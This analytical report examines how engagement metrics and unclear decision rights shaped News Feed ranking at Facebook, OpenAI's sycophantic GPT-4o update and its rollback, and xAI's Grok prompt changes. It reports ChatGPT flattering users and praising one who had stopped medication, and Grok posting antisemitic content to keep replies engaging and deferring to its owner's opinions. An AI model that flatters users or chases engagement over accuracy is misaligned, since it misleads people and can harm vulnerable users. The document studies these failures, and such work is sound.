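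In Business Insider's *A 'lobbyist who has to make the president happy'* (2021), Facebook spokesmen said that public policy was "just one of many groups consulted" and that no team's opinion counted for more than another's. The company also told Gizmodo that it had not withheld any News Feed change because of its potential effect on one party. According to Engadget's *Facebook documents show inner turmoil over approach to conservative content*, some managers were cautious for reasons other than pleasing politicians, arguing that penalizing outlets for low trust scores could also affect mainstream ones such as CNN.

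The data scientist's account and the company's conflict less than they seem to. If a launch needs every group in the review to agree, each group has a veto, even though none has more influence than the others. Neither he nor the spokesmen said whether a launch could go ahead over the policy team's objection. An executive might have had formal authority to overrule the team but rarely used it.

Such a review also favors the existing ranking, because the current formula needs no defense until someone proposes to change it. Anyone proposing a change that would cut a partisan publisher's traffic by a tenth has to justify it, even if the existing formula gave the publisher that traffic.

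Some directors supported the firewall. A September 2020 memo reported that they wanted to formally exclude political considerations, and The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules* notes that Facebook would not say what came of the idea. According to Business Insider, Google's content and public policy teams reported to different executives, and Twitter also kept the two teams separate. Separating the teams at Facebook would have stopped lobbyists from blocking a launch directly, but an executive above both teams could still have refused it for the same reasons.

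### Posts that were "bad for the world"

In November 2020 Facebook's engineers and data scientists posted the results of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad for the world, so the team trained a model to predict which posts users would judge that way and demoted those posts in the feed.

Roose and colleagues report that the first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, as intended. It also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook, which executives watched closely. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team therefore tried demoting a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

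The milder version had less effect because a mild demotion changes the order of two posts only when their scores are already close. In an invented example, a post that users would probably call bad for the world scores 100, and the best alternative scores 60. A strong demotion that multiplies the first score by 0.1 reduces it to 10, so the post drops far down the feed. A mild one that multiplies it by 0.7 reduces it to 70, so the post stays on top. Mild demotions therefore leave the most attractive bad posts where they were, and those are probably the posts that bring people back.

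A fall in sessions is also hard to interpret. Microsoft used sessions per user to judge Bing because people return to a search engine that helps them. People may open Facebook because they enjoyed it last time or to check on a quarrel. The surveys were supposed to distinguish good reasons to visit from bad ones, but the team had to weaken a correction based on the surveys because visits fell.

Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said that the company never made a change to News Feed "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority to make decisions. His statement is consistent with the summary, because the first version reduced the number of sessions, which is a different measure from time spent, and a metric can be decisive without being the only consideration.

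Cameron and colleagues list another internal experiment, in which a researcher turned off video autoplay. The researcher thought this might be good for users' well-being but would be hard to introduce widely, because MSI would fall immediately and users would have fewer long sessions.

### Emergency changes in 2020

Facebook accepted larger changes when they were temporary. A few days after the presidential election, employees showed Zuckerberg that false stories about discarded ballots and miscounted votes were among the most popular news on the site. They proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score for each publisher based on signals about the quality of its journalism. The score normally had little effect on ranking. Three people with knowledge of the decision told Roose and colleagues that Zuckerberg agreed.

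CNN, the New York Times and NPR became much more visible, while highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Roose and colleagues wrote for the New York Times, which benefited from the change, but Meta (2023), Facebook's parent company, confirmed in written answers to the Senate that it had used the measure temporarily and could do so again.

The change belonged to a set of "break glass" measures that staff had spent months preparing for a contested election. Facebook also lowered how certain its classifiers had to be that a post broke the rules before it was automatically removed. It limited live videos that seemed likely to be about the election. In April 2021, before the verdict in the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd, it again held back posts that its systems predicted would break rules on hate speech or violence.

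Employees asked at a staff meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters that there had "never been a plan" to make the changes permanent. John Hegeman, who ran News Feed, said the company would study and learn from them.

The New York Times' *Whistle-Blower to Accuse Facebook of Contributing to Jan. 6 Riot, Memo Says* (2021) reported that Haugen planned to accuse Facebook of contributing to the attack on the Capitol by relaxing its safeguards too soon. After the attack, the company restored measures it had undone, including a limit on the ranking weight for live video. Even under this emergency limit, a live video could count 60 times as much as a like, down from as much as 600 times.

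Clegg answered the accusation in his memo to staff. He wrote that Facebook had rolled the measures back after careful analysis, when conditions were closer to normal, and had kept some until February 2021. He called the measures "blunt instruments" and compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighborhood. The limits on live video, for example, had caught many harmless broadcasts unrelated to the election.

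### Why an emergency made it easier

The size of the loss must be part of the explanation. A change that lowers sessions by 1 percent loses the company about 0.06 percent of a year's sessions if it lasts three weeks, and 1 percent every year if it is permanent. An executive who isn't sure the metric is wrong can agree to the temporary change much more easily.

Facebook had also prepared the election measures before it knew what the false stories would be, so staff did not have to persuade every team in the middle of a crisis, and Zuckerberg could choose from a list. People at Microsoft likewise agreed on their criterion for experiments before they knew which launches it would favor.

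An emergency measure also lets everyone keep their existing goals without accepting that the ordinary formula is wrong or that a team's past gains were partly worthless. Policy staff can tell an angry publisher that its traffic fell because of the election and will soon recover, which is probably easier than telling it that Facebook has a permanently low opinion of its journalism.

Later experiments could also undo permanent changes. In another post from December 2020, the data scientist who criticized the policy team considered a penalty on posts likely to spread through resharing. He believed Facebook still judged experiments by total engagement, including the engagement the penalty was meant to discourage. If the penalty suppressed a popular kind of clickbait, any engineer who found another signal that happened to favor the same clickbait would have a successful launch. Such launches would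 hardly matter over three weeks, but over three years they could undo the penalty without anyone deciding to remove it.

Some of the reluctance was reasonable. A publisher score that helps large, established outlets during a crisis could keep out good new ones if it became permanent, and it would give one company lasting influence over which news organizations people see. These concerns are about how much weight the score should have, but they don't show that the usual weight was right. By calling the change temporary, Facebook could avoid deciding whether it was.

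Facebook made one of the emergency measures permanent. In 2020 it stopped recommending civic and political groups to users in the United States, and in early 2021 it decided to keep the policy and extend it worldwide. Removing a type of recommendation may have been easier to defend than ranking publishers, because the rule applied to all political groups.

Facebook can also reverse changes described as permanent. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) finds that Facebook's later changes made news less visible, especially news from low-quality sources. When the company reversed course in 2025, reactions to news rose again, most of all for low-quality sources.

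### Senator Coons's question

In April 2021 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on how social media algorithms amplify content. Afterwards, Senator Chris Coons asked Facebook in writing how it resolved tensions between "topline goal metrics and integrity metrics", and "who makes those decisions?"

Meta's reply is dated 22 February 2023, nearly two years after the hearing. The company told Coons that its process for setting goals and incentives was meant to build the best app over the long term, and that safety and security were an important part of judging the app's overall health. It did not name a person, team or committee, or describe how it resolved a conflict. Coons had also asked who set the threshold at which Facebook's review system treated a post as going viral, and Meta did not name anyone in that answer either.

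Coons got a slightly fuller answer when he asked about the metrics used for performance and pay. Meta wrote that it would not consider an organization successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. The answer did not address a team that reduces harm but sees its metrics fall, as happened in the first "bad for the world" test. Coons also asked whether Facebook had briefly tried setting goals that were not based on engagement and then given up, as the technology critic Tristan Harris had testified. Meta referred him to its earlier answer, which did not mention any such trial.

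In the same document, Meta also described a procedure called Integrity Review, in which people from several parts of the company assessed a proposed change against integrity criteria before launch. They looked for ways people might abuse it and for possible effects on prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. Integrity staff also worked inside the product groups and advised them during development.

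A review like this could have caught the employee's worry about emoji reactions in 2017. It would have been less useful by 2019, when the harmful weight was already live, because a review of proposed changes would have examined the fix, not the existing formula. Prevalence would not have measured much of the problem either, since a divisive post can attract thousands of angry reactions without breaking a rule. Meta wrote that "many" changes went through the review but did not explain which were exempt, who could block a launch or where a team could appeal.

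Communication researchers who compared Meta's public statements with the leaked documents found that goals such as healthy public debate and user well-being usually gave way to engagement in important decisions. The cases here mostly fit that finding. However, the researchers wrote that executives had shelved the "bad for the world" model, when Facebook had launched the milder version. The leaked documents also probably overrepresent disputes that the integrity staff lost. The election measures are an exception, at least for a few weeks. Zuckerberg approved the most important of them himself, and seven months earlier he had set the limit on the reshare proposal, so Meta could have named him to Coons as the person who decided the largest conflicts.

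## OpenAI: the GPT-4o update released over testers' doubts

When Senator Coons asked who decides between engagement and safety at Facebook, Meta named nobody. OpenAI has disclosed much more about one of its own decisions. In April 2025 it released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter people and agree with them far too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*. The update had done well in A/B tests, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published a frank account of its mistakes. But the account attributes every decision to "we", so it is still unclear who decided to trust the A/B tests over the testers' doubts.

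### How OpenAI trained the update

At the time, ChatGPT's default language model was GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

For each update, engineers trained the model on examples of ideal responses and then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote responses to a prompt, several reward signals scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. Together, the signals covered whether responses were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The signals and their relative weights made up the model's objective, which OpenAI could correct after release only by training the model further.

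The April update combined many small changes that staff had tested separately. Some were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

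A signal can lose its influence this way even if nobody lowers its weight. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The primary signal has a weight of 1. If one team gives user approval a weight of 0.4, the honest answer still wins, by 0.96 to 0.86. If a second team adds another 0.4 to that weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.22 to 1.12. Either team could have tested its own change alone and found that the honest answer still won.

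OpenAI offered this explanation as an early assessment, and other things may have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message, or system prompt, gives the model instructions before the user's first message. OpenAI also found that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

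OpenAI added the thumbs signal to a method it already relied on. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Engineers trained GPT-4o on the results. Early versions that relied heavily on these preferences scored little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them a great deal. One person who worked on the model said the rise in daily users was "like a 'wow' bump". Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but the engineers kept using them in later updates.

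If approval rises but science scores don't, that is a possible sign of proxy drift. It is weak evidence on its own, because people can have good reasons to prefer an answer that is clearer or kinder but no more accurate.

### How OpenAI reviewed it

OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
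| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who used it | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use | Positive |

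Of these, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning they could stop a release. It also measured hallucination (making things up) and deception, but mostly to track progress. A chatbot telling an ordinary user that his bad idea was brilliant did not fit the main category of harm that could stop a release.

The company had no launch test for sycophancy either, although its Model Spec said models should not be sycophantic. It could have run one, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to test sets that anyone can download. OpenAI's own researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

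The A/B test could not make up for this, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help judge whether it was better. If the training worked, users would rate the new model higher whether its answers had become more useful or only more flattering. An independent survey might have distinguished the two, for example by asking people a week later whether they had acted on ChatGPT's advice and regretted it.

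### The decision to release

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version called HH clearly won the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

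By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update, said the company began tracking use closely in early 2023. He said this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research and asked why it mattered whether people used the product. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, told the reporters that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

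Microsoft used much the same reasoning when it judged Bing by sessions per user. The reasoning is less convincing for a chatbot, since people may also come back because it flatters them. OpenAI had some evidence of this risk. In the fall of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This makes frequent use a doubtful sign of benefit, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may use it more.

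OpenAI's leaders had also received a more direct warning in March 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and others got a wave of strange emails. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check of HH. According to one of its members, the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language.

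OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It later wrote that it had launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and that this was the wrong decision. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it would have lost little by waiting a week or two to find out what was bothering the testers. With about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a mistake could do much more harm than a delay. The launch did have some justification at the time, because a tester's impression is hard to check, some of the testers were mainly worried about style, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague doubt would release very little.

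Neither OpenAI nor the New York Times reporters identify who made the choice. Turley oversaw the update and Altman announced it on X, but neither fact shows who gave final approval. In Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief, four former technology officials from US agencies asked how the release was approved and who was accountable for authorizing it. The Model Behavior team could evidently advise against HH. If the team had any right to block the release, it either did not use that right or was overruled.

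### What the testers had noticed

OpenAI and some of its employees give different impressions of how clearly the testers had described the fault. The company wrote that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that nobody had explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

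Both accounts could be accurate. The channel may not have counted as part of the formal testing, and the reporters do not say when the team created it, although they mention it before they describe the decision to launch. Either side may also have slanted its account, since OpenAI looks better if its experts missed the problem too, while the team benefits from having identified the problem and been overruled. At least some people in Model Behavior probably knew what was wrong, because the member who described the team's objections to HH complained of excessive praise, which is most of what sycophancy means.

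If the testers failed to recognize sycophancy, OpenAI mainly needed a better test. If they recognized it and management launched anyway, a test would give them a number to set against the A/B results, but they would also need someone who was required to take it seriously. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company mainly concluded that it urgently needed tests.

### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law collected more worrying examples, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

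The company watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Fortune reported that Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that free users had the old version back and paying users would follow.

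The most vocal users caught in a weekend what the A/B test had missed. They were not a representative sample, and the average user may still have liked HH, as the people in the test had. OpenAI trusted the complaints, presumably because it could read the conversations people were posting and see that the model's replies broke its Model Spec. It could have checked HH against the Model Spec before the launch.

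The rollback removed HH but did not repair the objective. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. But GG was better at math, science and coding than the versions before it. OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, and it could not restore an earlier personality while keeping them because each update combined many changes in a single model.

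OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the version it kept. However, the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does. GG, with its new instructions, was again the version most people used.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases cannot show how much of the harm came from sycophancy or which version caused it. OpenAI was poorly placed to find out that spring because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

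### A promise to block launches

OpenAI promised two kinds of changes, the first of which concerned the objective. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy once and find tiresome after a week. It may not help someone who believes for months that the chatbot is the only one who understands him, because he could be very satisfied the whole time. YouTube had the same problem with viewers who were happy with videos about a flat Earth.

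OpenAI also changed its grounds for stopping a launch. It said that it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each release and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block it. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Zuckerberg's condition for the reshare proposal, by contrast, had let a metric block a correction.

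But OpenAI did not say who would give the approval. If a release now needs Model Behavior's consent, the team has gained a veto, but if the same executives only have to consider its views, little has changed, because they did that in April and launched anyway. OpenAI also did not say how strong a doubt must be to block a launch, or who decides when testers disagree with one another or with the head of the product.

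OpenAI also planned to offer some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback. Vocal users had exposed HH, and similar people would probably volunteer, so this could catch an obvious fault early. It would be less good at catching harm to users in distress, who may be delighted with a model that is bad for them.

### Training against sycophancy

OpenAI made a more fundamental correction in August 2025 with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model. Engineers scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and made that score a reward signal, so training directly penalized flattery.

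The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of prompts likely to provoke sycophancy, and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI also measured a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users.

These are large improvements, and the second measurement is more convincing because it comes from real conversations. A model trained against a score can improve on it and still be sycophantic, for example by replacing open praise with subtler agreement. A week earlier, Georgetown Law had warned about sycophancy that is harder to detect and complained that OpenAI had not arranged for outsiders to verify its fixes. The new figures also came from OpenAI. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit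 Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

The correction came more than three months after the rollback, which had itself taken about a day. Many users disliked the result because they found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to shut down GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but within days Altman agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, quotes his Reddit message to them, which began "ok, we hear you all on 4o".

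That decision was more reasonable than the one in April. Adults who valued GPT-4o's warmth could choose it, and the safer model remained the default. But the people most eager to keep GPT-4o probably included some of those it was most likely to harm. Later, OpenAI's safety staff analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

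### Code Orange

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

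OpenAI had changed the model's objective in August, but daily use remained a goal metric. Making the model warmer and more flattering would have been one way to meet the goal, since HH had won its A/B test partly by bringing people back each day. Faster answers or new features could also have raised daily use, without the harm. The goal gave staff a reason to doubt the August correction whenever use was flat, though it did not require anyone to reverse it.

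Altman went further in early December, when he declared a "code red". Newsday reported that his memo to staff called for improving speed, reliability and personalization and postponing other products. According to Schechner and colleagues, he told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They interpret this as an instruction to rely more on the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They also report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst of that problem.

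Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, concludes that OpenAI was increasing its reliance on user feedback even if this made its models more sycophantic. The quoted words do not show that Altman would accept more sycophancy. Engineers could use more feedback and also penalize flattery, as they had begun to do with GPT-5. However, the same memo said that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking based on which of two models' answers to the same prompt people prefer. This ranking also measures approval, so a model can rise in it by being agreeable.

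The memo is also the clearest evidence of who can change the objective at OpenAI. When a chief executive tells staff how to improve a model through user signals, he is giving directions about its rewards. Testers and safety staff can object to the resulting model before launch, but they work for him, and their right to block it lasts only as long as he respects it, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue about organizations in general.

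Despite the push for growth, ChatGPT missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, almost ten months after it withdrew HH. It had announced in January that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates was about 100,000 people. Some of them begged Altman to keep it, and others tried to build copies on their own computers.

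The small share is weak evidence of the model's appeal, because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and restricted GPT-4o to paying customers the summer before. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model* reports that people involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues credited it with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. By early 2026, OpenAI would have lost few users by retiring it. Altman had said in August that OpenAI would watch how many people used the model when deciding how long to keep it, so even the retirement depended partly on a usage figure.

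### Tests and approval in 2026

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's later publications whether it kept its promise to test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's default models, has no section on sycophancy. It includes tests of emotional reliance, in which software simulates a difficult user over a long conversation. These tests cover part of the harm, but a model that discourages dependence can still praise a terrible business plan. OpenAI may have run sycophancy tests that it did not publish.

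OpenAI's tests conflicted again in the August update. In deliberately hard conversations about self-harm, 9.9 percent of responses from one of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, were unsafe, a statistically significant increase from 3.3 percent for the June version of its predecessor. But when OpenAI tested the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

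This resembles April 2025, when OpenAI also trusted live tests over a warning, but the evidence was better this time. OpenAI checked real conversations for the harm in question instead of relying on users' approval. The new model also did better on the hard conversations than the May version, which had given unsafe responses 14.8 percent of the time. But crises are rare, and an experiment with a limited number of users could easily miss an increase in them. Much therefore depends on who decides which test to believe, and the card doesn't identify that person because its discussion of the result again uses only "we".

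OpenAI has described some other rights to stop a system more concretely. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) mainly concerns a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks. The company required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can halt its work. The 2025 promise about chatbot behavior included no equivalent group of people. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

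In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies about sycophantic and delusional chatbot answers. The companies had until January 16 to commit to changes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) lists the requests, which include named executives responsible for the problem, independent audits, and recall procedures with a record of success. OpenAI's return to GG would have met the last request poorly, since GG had the same fault as the update it replaced.

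OpenAI has since moved its safety teams closer to the people who train its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that in 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put them under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Chen wrote that safety work should shape launch decisions earlier and more directly. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

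The April update gives both sides some support. The damage came from a choice of reward signals, and safety staff involved in that choice could have objected before anyone trained HH. But the Model Behavior team already worked closely on ChatGPT's personality and saw that something was wrong with HH before its release. The team was overruled because users in the A/B test liked the model. In the memo, as reported, Chen promises safety staff a role in such decisions but does not say that they can refuse a launch.

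## xAI: an engagement metric set by the owner, and unapproved prompt changes

OpenAI took more than three months to train a less flattering model, but it had changed ChatGPT's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation) in one night. In 2025, three changes to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong. These episodes are well documented because Grok replies publicly to people on X, Musk's social network. The evidence about how Musk measured Grok's success comes mostly from former employees, many of them anonymous.

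### Changing aims without training

Editing a system prompt changes a model's goal, for example from answering briefly to keeping the user talking, without changing the trained model or its reward signals. Lucas Hansen, of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that such an edit can alter a chatbot's behavior quickly without a full update. Whoever has the right to edit the prompt therefore has the right to change a live system's objective.

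xAI's updates only partly shifted Grok's political answers to the right. The New York Times tested Grok on political questions and found that by July 11, 2025, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them, according to The Decoder. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

The effects of a prompt change are also hard to predict. An engineer can calculate which posts a new ranking weight will move up, but not what a new sentence in the prompt will do to millions of conversations, because language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts", as the data ethics teacher Patrick Hall told NPR for *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The sentence has to be tested first, and the test is easy to skip when the edit takes so little work.

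### February: one employee

In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed this. He said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

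Babuschkin thought this showed that "the system is working as it should". He had a point about openness, since users could read the prompt and found the problem. But by his own account, one person had changed what a live product told the public without needing anyone else's approval. A colleague could have stopped the change only by happening to notice it. The instruction was also unusually crude. Users might not have objected to a line telling Grok to prefer official sources, even if it had protected the same two men.

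### May: a review that someone bypassed

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt for Grok's replies on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. Users noticed at once because the answers were so irrelevant. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them.

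Late the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that it said broke its policies. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes the edit to an xAI employee, based on the company's account, but xAI did not name the person. Platformer pointed out that Musk often shares similar claims about South Africa. That made people suspicious, but it is not evidence that he made or ordered the change.

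This time xAI said it had a review process for prompt changes and that someone had "circumvented" it, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A reviewer presumably had formal authority to refuse the edit but never got to use it.

According to IT-Online, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad change, usually after it has gone live. Only the review rule would let someone stop it beforehand, and xAI did not say who the reviewers were or whether the rule applied to Musk.

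Published prompts also show only part of what shapes Grok's answers. When someone asked for more openness about the other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point", according to The Decoder (2025). In the Wall Street Journal article *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, Saeedy (2025) notes that xAI does not publish the metrics its engineers use to tell Grok what makes a good answer.

### July: a change the owner wanted

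On June 17 Musk objected to Grok's reply that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly. He called this "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and wrote that he was working on it. Saeedy reports that xAI had completely rewritten the prompts on GitHub by July 6. The new prompts included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. When the New York Times tested Grok again, its reply associated the left with more violent incidents.

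Musk presumably thought he was correcting drift, since xAI advertised Grok as "truth-seeking" and he believed it was repeating the press's mistakes. But he identified the supposed error, decided it needed correcting and announced the change himself. The prompt log records the new wording, but not whether anyone checked that it made the answers more accurate.

On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and gave users advice on attacking a man who posts on X. The company shut down Grok's replies that day. That night, according to the GitHub logs, it removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

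A few days later, xAI apologized and gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update to another part of the code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, had accidentally restored some old instructions. Staff looked for the cause by running experiments, including ablations (removing parts of the instructions to see what changes). They blamed three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said that together these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

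The old instructions may well have been the main cause, because the worst posts came soon after that update. However, the programmer Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, which he attributed to the company publishing them by hand. xAI had promised less than two months earlier to publish every change, but anyone who relied on the public log would have missed a line that the company blamed for the posts.

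The monitoring also worked poorly. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but Grok kept posting for at least three more hours because the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., 16 hours in all. Members of Congress complained to Musk that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, in a letter reproduced by Senator Hickenlooper's office as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They asked which checks xAI had introduced since May, and whether tests had given any warning. xAI did not say who had approved the new prompts or the code update in the apology Engadget quotes. Musk could have stopped the July 6 rewrite, but he had asked for something like it.

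xAI had to edit the prompt again within a week. Asked what it thought, the new Grok 4 model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. The company added a line asking for independent analysis, as Willison (2025) recorded. By xAI's account, the model had deferred to the owner simply because it knew which company had made it.

### User active seconds

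In early 2026 the Washington Post published *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices. Two people said that in meeting after meeting he championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok.

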